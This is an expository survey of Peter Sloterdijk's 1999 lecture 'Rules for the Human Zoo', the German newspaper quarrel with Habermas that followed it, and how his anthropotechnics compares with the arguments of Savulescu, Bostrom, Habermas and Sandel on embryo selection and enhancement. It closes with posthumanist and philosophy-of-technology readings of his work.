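# Peter Sloterdijk in the posthumanism and transhumanism debates: reception and criticism

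## What did Sloterdijk say about engineering human beings, and why did it cause a scandal?

Peter Sloterdijk (born 1947) is a German philosopher and essayist who taught for many years at the State Academy of Design in Karlsruhe and was its rector from 2001 to 2015. He reached a wide public with *Critique of Cynical Reason* (1983) and later co-hosted a philosophy programme on German television for ten years, according to the biographical note in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Messenger of the Rope*. In debates about whether people should redesign themselves by technical means, though, he is known mainly for one lecture he gave in Bavaria in July 1999.

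Those discussions involve three terms that are easy to confuse. Humanism usually means the view that human beings have a special worth and can develop it through reason and education. Sloterdijk uses the word more narrowly, for the project of civilising people by having them read the right books. Posthumanism is a family of theories whose supporters deny that humans have a fixed essence, or a privileged place apart from animals, machines and environments. Transhumanism is a movement whose members want to use technology to extend human capacities and lifespan beyond their present limits. A posthumanist may not want to alter anyone's body, and many transhumanists hold quite traditional beliefs about reason and individual freedom.

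### The lecture at Elmau

Sloterdijk gave the lecture *Rules for the Human Zoo* on 17 July 1999 at Schloss Elmau, a castle in the Bavarian Alps, to a conference on philosophy after Martin Heidegger. An English version appeared in the journal *Environment and Planning D* in 2009, and the English translations differ in places. Marques (2002), in *Sobre as Regras para o parque humano de Peter Sloterdijk*, divides the fifty or so pages of the German book into thirteen on humanism as a culture of letters, seventeen on Heidegger, ten on Nietzsche, nine on Plato, and a page of conclusion. The remarks on genetics take up a small part, near the end of the pages on Nietzsche.

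Sloterdijk begins with a saying of the Romantic writer Jean Paul, that books are long letters to friends. An author writes to readers he will never meet, and those who take up the letter form a kind of literary society. Reading also trains them in patience and restrains their aggression. In ancient Rome the book competed with the amphitheatre, which had the opposite effect. Sloterdijk describes this as a contest between inhibiting and disinhibiting media, with the humanist on the side of the book. In the nineteenth century the nation states of Europe adopted the method by making the young read the national classics. They also made them serve in the national army, so the community of readers was never simply peaceful.

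Sloterdijk holds that reading no longer works as a way of taming people. Radio, television and computer networks now connect people in mass societies, and nobody can organise a large state or economy on the model of a reading circle. In a footnote he adds a fairly conventional worry that schools may lose to television and violent films, as books once lost to the theatres, unless some new structure of cultivation appears. These are his own views, and they lead him to ask in the rest of the lecture what could tame people instead.

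Heidegger asked in his *Letter on Humanism*, written in 1946, why anyone should want to restore humanism. He argued that Christians, Marxists and existentialists all take the human being for an animal with reason added, and so never ask what a human being is. He answered that humans are the "clearing" in which things show themselves as being, and that their task is to watch over Being like shepherds. Sloterdijk accepts much of the criticism but rejects the idea that humans have this task. He says the clearing has a history that is partly biological. Human infants are born unfinished, and their ancestors could raise such infants because they lived in sheltered groups and later in houses, where they domesticated themselves along with their animals. According to Marques, Sloterdijk thought the lecture's theoretical interest lay in this history and in the account of humanism as a medium, far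 more than in its brief speculations on genetics.

Sloterdijk argues that once people live in houses, they have to decide what sort of people will live there. He draws on Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, where Zarathustra walks among small houses and complains that virtue has turned the wolf into a dog and human beings into man's best domestic animals. Nietzsche saw this as breeding (*Züchtung*) as well as taming: some people had deliberately produced harmless people, and a struggle was coming between those who breed humans small and those who would breed them great. Up to this point Sloterdijk is expounding Nietzsche, but he then says that Nietzsche probably went too far. He thinks a breeding "without breeder", a drift of biology and culture that nobody directs, is more likely than a league of breeders with a plan. He still suspects that schools have always selected people as well as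 taught them. He expresses this in puns that Thies (1999), in *Die Sloterdijk-Debatte*, expected some readers to dislike: *Lesen* and *Auslesen* (reading and selecting), *Lektionen* and *Selektionen* (lessons and selections).

Here Sloterdijk moves from diagnosis to something like a recommendation, made in his own name. He says that technology increasingly makes people the ones who select, whether or not they sought the role. Some will want to keep their innocence by refusing to use this power, but he thinks such refusals usually fail because they only leave the choice to God, chance or other people. He concludes that it will probably be necessary to accept the role and formulate a "codex of anthropotechnology". Anthropotechnology, or anthropotechnics, is his word for the techniques by which human beings shape themselves and one another. He does not say what the codex should contain, who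 should write it, or whether it would permit more than it forbids.

The sentence that caused most of the scandal comes shortly afterwards. In it, Sloterdijk asks whether long-term development will lead to a genetic reform of the species, whether a future anthropotechnology will get as far as the explicit planning of traits, and whether humanity will be able to move, as a species, from "birth fatalism" to optional birth and prenatal selection. He calls the prospect blurred and uncanny, and he demands nothing. But the question is hardly neutral, because it follows an argument that abstention is sterile, and "fatalism" is a loaded name for leaving a child's traits to chance.

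The last long part of the lecture is a reading of Plato's dialogue the *Statesman*. Plato's main speaker describes ruling as the herding of two-legged animals, and the ruler as a weaver who joins brave characters to moderate ones and discards the natures that do not fit. This ruler is unelected and governs by knowledge. Sloterdijk mostly reports Plato's argument. He does remark that a modern reader, with fascist eugenics in the past and biotechnology ahead, cannot miss how explosive the passage is, but he otherwise does little to distance himself from Plato. The lecture ends with no one in the role of selector, as Sloterdijk observes that the gods have withdrawn and the sages after them, leaving only their writings behind.

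### The quarrel in the newspapers

Marques reports that Sloterdijk had presented an earlier version of the Elmau lecture in Basel two years before, without much reaction. Journalists attended the lecture at Elmau. Graumann (2000), in *Experts on philosophical reflection in public discourse*, traces the affair to a report by Martin Meggle in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* of 31 July, which set off a series of readers' letters, mainly about whether the audience had been scandalised. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* also ran an alarmed account. Few of the people arguing about the lecture had seen the text.

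The national weeklies took it up in September. Thomas Assheuer's "The Zarathustra Project" appeared in *Die Zeit* on 2 September 1999. (At least one later bibliography gives December, but the Serbian translation from Fabrika knjiga gives the September date with the issue number, and Thies and Graumann agree.) Assheuer wrote that Sloterdijk had in mind a working group of true philosophers and genetic engineers, free of democracy, who would revise the species by selection and breeding. Much of Assheuer's evidence comes from the pages on Plato. He recognised that Sloterdijk was reporting Plato's views there, but argued that the lack of comment was a pretence and that Plato supplied the real model. This reading is possible, since Sloterdijk so often speaks through others. But Assheuer got the passage on the codex wrong. He wrote that Sloterdijk insisted an elite must not give up the "role of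 selector", whereas Sloterdijk had said that people in general were landing in that role without having pushed for it.

Assheuer had better evidence, which later summaries often leave out, that Sloterdijk had taken up the theme before his Elmau lecture. In a volume he edited at the start of the 1990s, Sloterdijk wrote approvingly of a "biologism" that aimed at an intelligent humanity. He expressly ruled out rule by a class of genetically superior people, but added that nothing could be worse than what happens when intelligent and nobler people do not select.

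Reinhard Mohr followed in the news magazine *Der Spiegel* with "Breeder of the Superman". The summary under its headline, which Marques quotes, presented Sloterdijk's question about prenatal selection as a programme he was promoting, and said his speech bore traces of fascist rhetoric.

On 9 September *Die Zeit* printed two open letters from Sloterdijk under the title "Critical Theory Is Dead". The shorter was addressed to Assheuer and the longer to Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), then the leading figure of critical theory, the tradition of social criticism that began in Frankfurt between the wars. Sloterdijk alleged that Habermas had telephoned people from Hamburg to Jerusalem to turn them against the lecture, had sent pirated copies to former students in the press with instructions on how to misread it, and had ordered both alarmist articles while keeping his own name out of them. He also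 complained that Habermas, a theorist of democratic dialogue, had talked about him with many people but never with him. Sloterdijk declared that critical theory had died on 2 September, the day Assheuer's article appeared.

Habermas answered in *Die Zeit* on 16 September with a short letter, saying that he had no interest in Sloterdijk's work and denying that he had instigated the controversy. In a passage Thies quotes, Habermas wrote that Sloterdijk was unreflectively repeating the conservative sociologist Arnold Gehlen's complaints about moralising intellectuals, and that even the embittered late Gehlen would have hesitated to join in the fanfare about trembling rotten bones. The rotten bones come from a Nazi marching song. Thies had little use for the lecture as philosophy, but he thought Habermas had gone beyond what anyone should have to put up with.

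The accusation that Habermas arranged the attack has some support. Van Tuinen (2011), who sides with Sloterdijk, says in *Transgenous Philosophy* that Habermas sent several journalists a letter with instructions for critical articles, and that the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published a facsimile of it on 16 September. Radical Philosophy's *Flirting with fascism*, which is hostile to Sloterdijk, also accepts that Habermas seems to have written letters and made telephone calls against the lecture. This amounts to lobbying, and perhaps to more than Habermas admitted. But he was not responsible for the whole affair, because Meggle's report and the readers' letters came weeks before either of the articles he is supposed to have ordered. Assheuer, who had gone back to a book from the early 1990s for evidence, may also not have needed much prompting.

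Sloterdijk told a Brazilian newspaper that Habermas had called the lecture "genuinely fascist" in a letter to Assheuer. Marques could not find the letter or confirm its contents, and Thies says only that Habermas seems to have used such a phrase in private. In his published letter of 16 September, Habermas insinuates something similar but does not use the word "fascist".

The general public could first read the lecture in that same issue of *Die Zeit*, after two weeks of being told what was in it. A week later, in the same newspaper, the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat, whose Jewish family had fled the Nazis, asked why Sloterdijk had chosen the word "selection", which reminded Tugendhat of the ramp at Auschwitz. *Der Spiegel* put the quarrel on its cover on 27 September, showing Hitler, Nietzsche, Dolly the cloned sheep and the video-game heroine Lara Croft around a muscular statue in the Nazi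 style. The controversy died down during October.

Tugendhat's question partly explains the scale of the scandal. Sloterdijk, who enjoys provocation, had freely used *Züchtung* and *Selektion*, words with a Nazi past, without much guidance on how to take them. The law mattered too. Graumann points out that the German Embryo Protection Act already prohibited testing embryos before implantation, altering the germ line and cloning human beings, and that a campaign to relax the ban on embryo testing was under way. Thies suspects that rivalry also played a part, in a struggle for cultural leadership that extended to who would have most influence at Suhrkamp, which published both Sloterdijk and Habermas. Marques argues that the affair had more to do with a loosening of the post-war rules for speaking about German history than with fear of genetics. Graumann's survey of the articles partly supports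 this view, since breeding was not the topic that contributors discussed most. The questions that occupied academic bioethicists, such as the protection of embryos and the rights of parents and future children, did not come up at all.

### Anthropotechnics after the scandal

In his letter to Assheuer, Sloterdijk came closest to stating an ethical rule at the time. Van Tuinen summarises it as saying that medical optimisation for individuals is legitimate but biopolitics for groups is not. Biopolitics here means governing populations through their bodies, health and reproduction. The rule fits awkwardly with his lecture, in which he had asked about a change across the whole species. Habermas later addressed the substance of the matter in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001).

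In the essays collected in *Not Saved* (2001), Sloterdijk divided his central term, anthropotechnics, into two kinds. Primary anthropotechnics shape people through education, discipline and training, while secondary anthropotechnics intervene directly in their genes. He could then argue that human beings never existed in a natural state that technology later invaded, because child-rearing, schooling and marriage rules were shaping them before anyone knew about DNA. He had made the same point in a 1999 interview, which Graumann cites, saying that class, caste and marriage rules had always selected people. The historical claim is hard to dispute, but he would need a further argument to show that a gene edit and a school lesson raise the same moral questions.

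In "The Operable Man", a lecture of 2000, Sloterdijk contrasted two kinds of technology. Allotechnology forces material to serve ends foreign to it. A carpenter who saws a trunk into planks, or an engineer who blasts a road through a hillside, treats matter as having no organisation worth respecting. Homeotechnology works with the organisation a thing already has. A genetic engineer, for example, uses the cell's own code and the machinery that reads it. Sloterdijk based this contrast on a claim about information. He argued that European philosophers had divided the world into subjects and objects, or masters and raw material, and that genes and computers fit neither side because they are matter that carries information. He thought people who understood this would find that they get further by cooperating with such things than by dominating them.

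From this he concludes that nothing alien happens to human beings when they expose themselves to further technical production, and that there is nothing perverse in their changing themselves, provided they act with enough insight into their biological and social nature. He concedes that the old habits of mastery persist and could take over the new techniques. This concession matters because the contrast describes how a technique operates but not what it is for. An engineer can respect every mechanism of a cell and still pursue an end that is foreign to the person who grows from it.

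In *You Must Change Your Life* (2009), Sloterdijk shifted the emphasis of the term "anthropotechnics" to practice. He used it for the mental and physical routines by which people in different cultures have tried to protect themselves against the risks of life and the certainty of death. The book's title comes from the last line of a Rilke poem in which a broken statue of Apollo seems to address the person looking at it. Sloterdijk defines practice as any operation that maintains or improves a person's ability to perform it again. By this definition people practise all the time, mostly without noticing, and become what they repeatedly do. Monks, athletes, musicians and acrobats practise deliberately. He regards religions as misunderstood systems of exercise.

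In the book, people usually shape themselves, which removes much of what had alarmed readers in 1999. Sloterdijk adds that modern people also let others operate on them, such as the patient under general anaesthetic who hands his body to a surgeon for the sake of his own later life. An embryo makes no such choice, but Sloterdijk gives prenatal selection only a marginal place in the book.

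## How does he differ from enhancement advocates and from Habermas and Sandel?

Sloterdijk asked in 1999 whether humanity would arrive at prenatal selection, and couples can now buy a form of it. In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a service that lets in vitro fertilisation patients compare their embryos by predicted disease risk and by traits such as height and intelligence. Suppose a couple has five embryos and will transfer one. One of the five has inherited Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood. The other four seem healthy, but the company's report ranks them by risk of heart disease, likely height and likely score on intelligence tests. These rankings are statistical estimates and far less certain than the Tay-Sachs finding.

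Advocates of human enhancement (improving people beyond health rather than curing them) would let the couple pass over the embryo with the disease. So would Sandel and Sloterdijk, and Habermas would at least consider allowing it. They disagree about the other four embryos.

### The case for choosing

The Australian bioethicist Julian Savulescu argued in a 2001 paper that the couple should use the whole report. His principle of procreative beneficence is that parents who could have any of several children should pick the one whose life is likely to go best or, if there is a tie, one of those at the top. He starts with two embryos that are identical except that one is predisposed to asthma. Most people would choose the other, although a life with asthma is well worth living. Savulescu thinks asthma matters here only because it makes a life go worse. If a poor memory also makes a life go worse,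 parents have the same kind of reason to avoid it. He thinks other people may try to persuade the couple but must not force them.

Much depends on what "should" means. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) objects that Savulescu moves from saying parents have some reason to want the best for their children to saying they are morally obliged to try for the best child possible. The asthma case seems to support only the weaker claim. The couple could have reason to prefer the top-ranked embryo and still do nothing wrong by letting the clinic pick any healthy one.

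Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford and a leading transhumanist, asks only that parents have a broad right to decide which reproductive technologies to use. He would let society limit that right to protect a child from real harm, but he thinks parental choice is clearly better than leaving the child to blind chance (Bostrom, 2005, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*).

Most of Bostrom's paper addresses the fear that enhancement would deprive people of their dignity. He distinguishes dignity as a moral status, the right of everyone to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. He sees no reason why greatly enhanced descendants should lack either. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people without taking it from anyone else. He also answers the worry that enhanced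 people would enslave the rest, noting that the tallest nine-tenths of a population could already gang up on the shortest tenth, and that laws and institutions help prevent such things.

### Whether the choice wrongs the child

Habermas worries more about the relation between parents and the child whose genes they choose than about the dignity of future beings. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003, first published in German in 2001), he attacks liberal eugenics, meaning genetic selection or modification left to parents instead of the state. He rejects its defenders' claim that choosing a child's genes is much like choosing her school, for three connected reasons.

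Habermas begins with what a person needs in order to see herself as the author of her own life. All parents have plans for their children, but they pursue them by talking, so a child can answer, and can later reject the plans or work through the damage in therapy. If her parents choose her genes, she cannot answer, and an intention she rejects stays fixed in her body. Habermas sees no harm if she happens to share their wish, for example that she be musical, but they cannot know this beforehand. His worry is that she knows someone designed her, and he does not assume that genes dictate behaviour. He admits that people might get used to this knowledge and stop minding.

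Habermas's second reason concerns equality. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents. They will always be their parents' descendants, but this concerns only their existence and does not determine their qualities. A designed person, however, can never change places with her designer. Habermas thinks a community of free and equal people depends on having no such permanently one-sided relations.

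The third reason is consent. A doctor who treats an embryo can regard it as a future patient and presume that this patient would agree. Habermas allows this presumption only for extreme evils that practically everyone would want to avoid, so parents who want a taller child cannot make it. He grants that the line is hard to draw, and even says that a stronger immune system or a longer life would be an improvement compatible with the aims of medicine. So it is not obvious which side of the line the couple's heart-disease ranking falls on.

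Much of this argument is about altering a genome, but the couple only chooses among embryos that chance has produced. Had they chosen differently, this child would not exist. Habermas treats selection separately. He objects that parents create embryos on condition that they pass a test, and decide whether each will live by looking at its qualities. When parents can compare several embryos, they also go from checking for disease to looking for the best one. Presumed consent becomes harder to apply even for Tay-Sachs, since a discarded embryo can never confirm it, as a treated patient might. The child who is born has a weaker complaint than a designed child would, though she may still grow up knowing that her parents picked her for her test scores.

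The usual reply to the argument from autonomy is that nobody chooses her own genes. The American political philosopher Michael Sandel makes this reply in *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), where he says that a child whose parents did not design her is still subject to the genetic lottery. He is addressing the argument in general and does not name Habermas there. Bostrom says much the same to Habermas directly, and adds that health and talent usually open more paths than they close. But Habermas had already granted that everyone depends on a genome. He objects to depending on another person's intention, which the genetic lottery does not involve. This would be his answer to De Carvalho Leal (2010), who asks in *Habermas, Ratzinger e Sloterdijk* where Habermas gets the idea that original genes are ethically freer than modified ones.

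Bostrom has a better argument, which he presents as a parody. If playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would ban it for fear that a violinist might later learn her parents had "programmed" her. Yet her parents would also have acted on an intention before she could respond, and she could not undo the result. If Habermas would allow playing Mozart, he needs to explain what else is wrong with genetic enhancement.

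The sociologist Armin Nassehi raised another difficulty in *Das Leben, ein Text* (2000), before the book came out. He asks why a person with a natural genome should not blame his parents for relying on the biological accident that produced him. Once people can choose, declining to choose is also a decision, and the child can hold someone responsible for it. Sloterdijk used the same logic at Elmau to argue against refusing the power of selection. Habermas comes close to conceding the point when he writes that, where eugenics is an established practice, parents unsettle equality between the generations by failing to act as well as by acting.

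### What happens to the parents

Another reason Sandel sets autonomy aside is that it cannot explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance only themselves. He objects to the wish to control. He argues that enhancement expresses a "drive to mastery" that leaves no room for appreciating talents as gifts, and that this would be a fault in the couple even if their child never suffered from it. Borrowing a phrase from the theologian William F. May, he says parents should have an "openness to the unbidden". He accepts medicine because healing lets a child's natural capacities flourish, so in his view the couple may avoid Tay-Sachs but should not select for height.

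Sandel expects enhancement to weaken humility and solidarity and to make responsibility a burden. He argues that parents learn humility by loving children whose qualities they could not choose, and that they would no longer learn it if they specified those qualities. Responsibility would grow, so that a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might blame him for being too short. Solidarity depends on chance, because people share risks through insurance when they do not know who will fall ill, and the successful owe something to the less fortunate because their talents were luck. If successful people came to think of themselves as self-made, they would feel that they owed less.

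Sandel's point about responsibility is almost the same as Nassehi's, but Sandel uses it as a reason to hold back from enhancement. That may not help the couple, because people could blame them for holding back too. A legal ban would relieve them of the decision, although legislators would then have to answer for it. Sandel's argument about solidarity has a gap. A woman whose parents paid for her good genes did not earn them. She was lucky to have those parents, so she has as much reason to share as if she had got the genes by chance. Sandel could reply that she will not see it that way, but that is a prediction about her feelings, which may or may not prove true.

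Defenders of enhancement say that choosing genes resembles paying for tutors and tennis camps. Sandel agrees, but he treats the resemblance as a reason to criticize the tutoring as well. His argument therefore doesn't require a sharp boundary between genes and upbringing, whereas Habermas's does.

### What Sloterdijk would permit

Sloterdijk was fairly direct in an interview from about 2001, published in English by Logos as *Animal Rights, Gene Technology, And Human Breeding*. He said that preventing the severest hereditary diseases, once doctors can do it, would be an act of responsibility. He refused to describe such diseases as part of a divine plan, and said he did not believe in a God who created harelips.

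He thought the question of when an embryo acquires human dignity was badly put, because it relies on an old metaphysics of substance that few people still hold consistently. He preferred to speak of guardianship, a binding relation to someone who cannot yet speak for himself. Protection would increase in steps. An embryo a few days old receives the least, partly because so many are lost naturally before anyone notices. It gains more once it has implanted in the womb, and from around the middle of pregnancy nobody may deny its rights. On this view the couple, as informed guardians, may discard the embryo with Tay-Sachs. They would also have considerable freedom to decide what happens to the embryos they do not transfer.

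Sloterdijk called the idea of breeding a superman or a talented mutant laughable, morally and anthropologically. He blamed perfectionism on narcissistic people, not on gene technology, and then wondered how anyone could forbid it. He agreed that there would be cause for anxiety if people could produce complex traits on purpose, but said that this would remain a fable for the foreseeable future. The couple still cannot order a trait, but they can act on rankings that predict one, and he did not say whether a good guardian would do so.

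He was no clearer about where disease ends. When the interviewers asked whether the state should specify which disabilities justify an abortion, he answered that politicians should decide with advisers, after discussion and under checks and balances. This describes a procedure but gives the advisers no standard to apply. Even his example of a harelip is puzzling, since surgeons can repair a cleft lip and it is hardly among the most severe diseases.

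Like Bostrom, Sloterdijk believes that nature deserves no special reverence and that human beings are partly their own product. Bostrom also believes that human nature can be improved and defends the people who want to improve it, whereas Sloterdijk is more interested in why they want to. He said in the interview that myths of health and longer life were taking over the role of religion, and that in America they were merging with the illusions of the stock market. He also expected some attempts to alter human beings to go horribly wrong, and thought the results would serve as warnings. Here he sounds more like a sceptical observer of the enhancement movement than a member.

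Sloterdijk tends to ask how human beings were made before asking what may be done to them, an approach that comes from his account of evolution. He told the interviewers that even the flat, snoutless human face is an effect of culture, because people who lived sheltered lives kept juvenile features into adulthood. The example supports his claim that there is no untouched human nature for technology to invade. In *Contra habermas and towards a critical theory of human nature*, Moss (2006) makes a related complaint from within Habermas's own tradition, arguing that Habermas retreated from his earlier interest in anthropology when he rejected liberal eugenics.

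But Habermas can accept this whole history. He worries about a particular person who made the choice and whom the child can hold to account. Nobody intended the flat human face, and Sloterdijk's breeding "without breeder" involves no such person. The marriage rules Sloterdijk cites are a better precedent, since some families did choose partners with the offspring in mind, but they could not compare the possible children and keep one.

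Sloterdijk and Habermas disagree in a similar way about homeotechnology, Sloterdijk's name for techniques that work with the organisation a thing already has. Habermas quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who says that an engineer working on dead matter is the only one acting, while a biotechnologist collaborates with an active living system. This is close to Sloterdijk's own view, but Habermas concludes that someone who collaborates with the cell to produce what only the parents want is still using the child as a means.

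Sloterdijk and Habermas never argued this out, and de Carvalho Leal describes the debate between them as formally non-existent. In his book, Habermas scoffs at self-styled Nietzscheans who fantasise about man-breeders and the power of selection. These phrases are very close to the Elmau lecture, but he names nobody in the passage. Kaelin (2006), in *Bioethics*, explains the mismatch by saying that Sloterdijk thinks in centuries or millennia and Habermas about current German law. This explanation fits the lecture better than the interview, in which Sloterdijk talks about embryos at the four-cell stage. Kaelin also says that Sloterdijk looks forward to genetic engineering, which seems too strong because Sloterdijk saw cause for anxiety in it.

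### Dworkin and Žižek

Two well-known foreign philosophers replied to the lecture in German newspapers in September 1999, and *Radical Philosophy* summarised both replies soon afterwards. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, defended genetic engineering in *Die Zeit*. He thought the fear of playing God was mistaken and saw no essential difference between gene technology and earlier inventions. In his view, moral thinking had always developed along with technical progress and would do so again. *Radical Philosophy* calls him right-wing, although he was one of the best-known liberal egalitarians of his time. It suggests that he would rely on something like public grants so that poor parents could choose too, and objects that they would more likely get a narrow choice marketed as freedom.

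In a passage that Habermas quotes, Dworkin calls the line between chance and choice the backbone of our morality, and says that people fear designing other people because it would move that line. Habermas accepts this diagnosis and calls for caution, whereas Dworkin trusted people to work out new rules once the line had moved.

Slavoj Žižek, the Slovenian philosopher, replied in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, comparing Sloterdijk's ideas to the film *Gattaca*, in which employers sort people by their genes. He predicted that selection would reproduce existing inequalities in a stricter form, even if its supporters meant to make people more equal. He also argued that our bodies are partly opaque to us, and that this opacity shapes our experience and leaves room for freedom, which we would lose if we came to see the whole body as something to choose. Habermas later made a related argument, that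 people experience their freedom against something not at anyone's disposal. Žižek's version seems to fit adults who redesign themselves better than the couple's child, who has chosen nothing. He also took Sloterdijk to be proposing a programme and trusting technology to deliver a better life, which goes further than the lecture does.

### Transhumanist readers

Transhumanists took little notice of Sloterdijk. One reaction survives in the archive of the Extropians mailing list, an early meeting place of the movement. Hubert Mania (2002) praised *Critique of Cynical Reason* and Sloterdijk's lively language but complained about Heidegger's influence on his sentences. He found the Elmau lecture indigestible. Sloterdijk seemed to him to have no concept of human enhancement and to have argued neither for nor against it, only that genetic manipulation was on its way. Mania also thought Sloterdijk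 was well informed about the posthuman future but would have ethical objections to transhumanist values.

This is one reader's opinion, based partly on memory, and it doesn't show what other members thought. It still fairly describes a gap in Sloterdijk's argument. Savulescu at least tries to say what makes one embryo a better choice than another, but Sloterdijk offers no such measure in the lecture or the interview.

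The German philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner would be the most likely link. In a 2009 essay he argued, against Bostrom, that Nietzsche's overhuman and the transhumanists' posthuman are alike in fundamental ways and not only on the surface. The discussion that followed was mainly about Nietzsche. *Rules for the Human Zoo* (2012), a blog note that borrows the title of Sloterdijk's lecture, suggests that Habermas's suspicion of Nietzsche, Heidegger and Sloterdijk might extend to Sorgner. It also suggests that Sorgner's transhumanism has something in common with the technological optimism of Gotthard Günther, a theorist of cybernetics whom Sloterdijk recommends. But these are a third party's passing associations, and they do not show that Sorgner took anything from Sloterdijk.

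In his 2005 paper, Bostrom answers Habermas by name but does not mention Sloterdijk. This may be partly because the journal translation of Sloterdijk's lecture did not appear until 2009. A transhumanist looking for an ally would also have found little to use in the lecture.

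## What have posthumanists and philosophers of technology made of him, and what does he offer on AI?

Transhumanists mostly ignored Sloterdijk, but he found readers among posthumanists and philosophers of technology. They are drawn more to his account of how human beings came about than to his remarks on genetics. He thinks that tools, dwellings and language turned a prehuman animal into a human one, whereas people usually suppose that humans existed first and then began to make tools.

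### Tools before humans

In *Peter Sloterdijk’s Philosophy of Technology*, Ferreira de Barros, Pavanini and Lemmens (2023) piece the argument together from books he wrote over four decades. Most animals have to fit their surroundings or die. Early hominins kept danger at a distance by throwing stones, and later with fire, torches and palisades. Natural selection was weaker inside this protected space, which helps to explain how they could raise the unfinished infants Sloterdijk had described at Elmau. But the shelter also favoured those who quickly learned to use and maintain it. They left more offspring, and their descendants built better shelters. On this account, the human body is more a result of technical behaviour than its cause.

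The sociologist Arnold Gehlen argued that humans need culture because nature equipped them so badly. Sloterdijk says instead that humans are a luxury product, an animal pampered by its own defences. He takes much of this account from the zoologist Adolf Portmann and the sociologist Dieter Claessens, and calls it a "fantastical reconstruction". Biologists would accept that tools and social life changed the selection pressures on the people who had them. Sloterdijk's further claim that this process explains what Heidegger called the clearing is much harder to test.

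This account separates Sloterdijk from humanists who think that education brings out a human nature and that technology threatens it from outside. He thinks there was never such a nature to protect. His difference from transhumanists is less obvious, since they also believe that evolution produced us and could have produced something else. But advocates of enhancement usually start with an adult who already has wishes, such as a better memory or a longer life, and ask whether technology can satisfy them. Sloterdijk thinks earlier techniques also shaped the person who has these wishes, so he can't simply measure improvement by whether the wishes are satisfied.

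Sloterdijk was suspicious of the wish for invulnerability early on. In *Critique of Cynical Reason* he attacked Friedrich Dessauer, a Weimar-era philosopher of technology, whose theory seemed to him to require a subject who has become all prosthesis and so can no longer suffer. Ferreira de Barros and colleagues think this anticipates Sloterdijk's later view that transhumanist hopes for an invulnerable human being are impractical and implausible.

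The philosopher Eduardo Mendieta places Sloterdijk beyond both posthumanism and transhumanism. This is reasonable, since Sloterdijk rejects a fixed human essence and has little interest in upgrading humans, but he might object that it puts him too far from humanism. Van Tuinen quotes him as saying that one has to become a cybernetician to remain a humanist, and as looking for a "humanism after humanism". Cybernetics is the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves through feedback. Sloterdijk seems to have meant that anyone who still cares about forming human beings must now understand the systems that form them, of which books are only one.

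### What is left of humanity

If humans have no essence, it is unclear what "humanity" still refers to. Van Tuinen looks for a positive answer in Sloterdijk's writing about birth. Followers of Kant measured people against the mature, rational beings they were supposed to become. Heidegger rejected this ideal, but he too judged people by something they had not yet achieved, a proper attention to Being. Sloterdijk starts from birth instead. Like Hannah Arendt, he stresses that everyone arrives in a world already under way, without having asked to, and has to keep making new beginnings in it. A person "assumes" himself when he takes responsibility for everything that follows from his existence.

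Van Tuinen concludes that for Sloterdijk, humanity is no longer a moral concept but a poetical one, in the old Greek sense of making. Humanity becomes the art of creating transitions from one form of life to another. This is a positive idea, but it doesn't help distinguish a good transition from a terrible one.

Van Tuinen does not consider this a fault, because he thinks critics were wrong to read Sloterdijk as a moral philosopher. He even says that the call at Elmau for a codex of anthropotechnology can only be ironic. His evidence includes a 2000 interview in which Sloterdijk said that people should discuss ontology and logic before ethics. But someone can postpone ethics without being ironic, and Sloterdijk made the proposal in his own name. Van Tuinen's reading removes an inconsistency, but it also means that the lecture's one practical suggestion was not meant seriously.

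Sloterdijk gives a better answer in *You Must Change Your Life*, with his account of practice. It keeps the ability to change through effort, which humanists valued, without requiring everyone to become the same kind of person.

Keith Ansell-Pearson, a British Nietzsche scholar, thinks Sloterdijk gave up too much of the older idea, above all autonomy. His paper *The transfiguration of existence and sovereign life* (2009) presents Nietzsche's basic thesis as the view that existence cannot be corrected but can be transfigured. Nietzsche's model is Greek tragedy. In the legend he retells, the forest god Silenus says that the best thing for a human being is never to have been born. The Greeks took this seriously and still wanted long lives. They made art in which they could face suffering and affirm life along with it. Correcting existence would mean removing the tragic conditions themselves,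 through politics, reason or redesign. Ansell-Pearson therefore considers Nietzsche a poor ally for transhumanists, who treat mortality as a technical problem.

Ansell-Pearson has two complaints against Sloterdijk. The first concerns *Thinker on Stage*, Sloterdijk's book on Nietzsche's *The Birth of Tragedy*. Sloterdijk turned ethics there into a kind of cybernetics, in which people deal with breakdowns and keep living processes in balance, and he argued that Nietzsche had done away with the autonomous subject. Ansell-Pearson replies that Nietzsche wanted to educate people who were strong enough to direct their own lives. The second complaint is that, at Elmau, Sloterdijk brought genetic manipulation into a discussion of Nietzsche's "breeding". Ansell-Pearson calls this the wrong kind of technology, because Nietzsche's main instrument was education. That education included the thought of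 eternal recurrence, in which a person imagines having to live the same life again without end.

Sloterdijk largely conceded the second complaint in *You Must Change Your Life*, published the same year as Ansell-Pearson's essay. In a passage that van Tuinen cites, he says that Nietzsche has no eugenics beyond the advice to choose a partner in good light and with one's self-respect intact. The rest, he says, is training, discipline, education and self-design, and the superman stands for an artistic, even acrobatic, programme. He had not said this at Elmau, which left him more open to criticism in the newspapers.

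He concedes less on autonomy. The people in his book shape themselves, but with exercises that others devised, and modern people increasingly rely on experts to act on them. Ansell-Pearson could reply that somebody still has to decide which exercises are worth doing and which expert to trust. A theory of training doesn't explain how people make these decisions well.

### Technology and the damaged planet

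Arianne Conty's objection concerns what human techniques have done to everything else. In the title of Conty (2016), *The Evil Berger in the Good Berger’s Habit*, "Berger" means shepherd. Heidegger had argued that there was barbarism inside humanism because humanists encouraged people to treat the world as material to calculate and control. Conty credits Sloterdijk with finding something similar hidden in Heidegger, whose gentle shepherd of Being has a double who breeds and slaughters. She also quotes Sloterdijk's remark that modern people think like vegetarians and live like carnivores.

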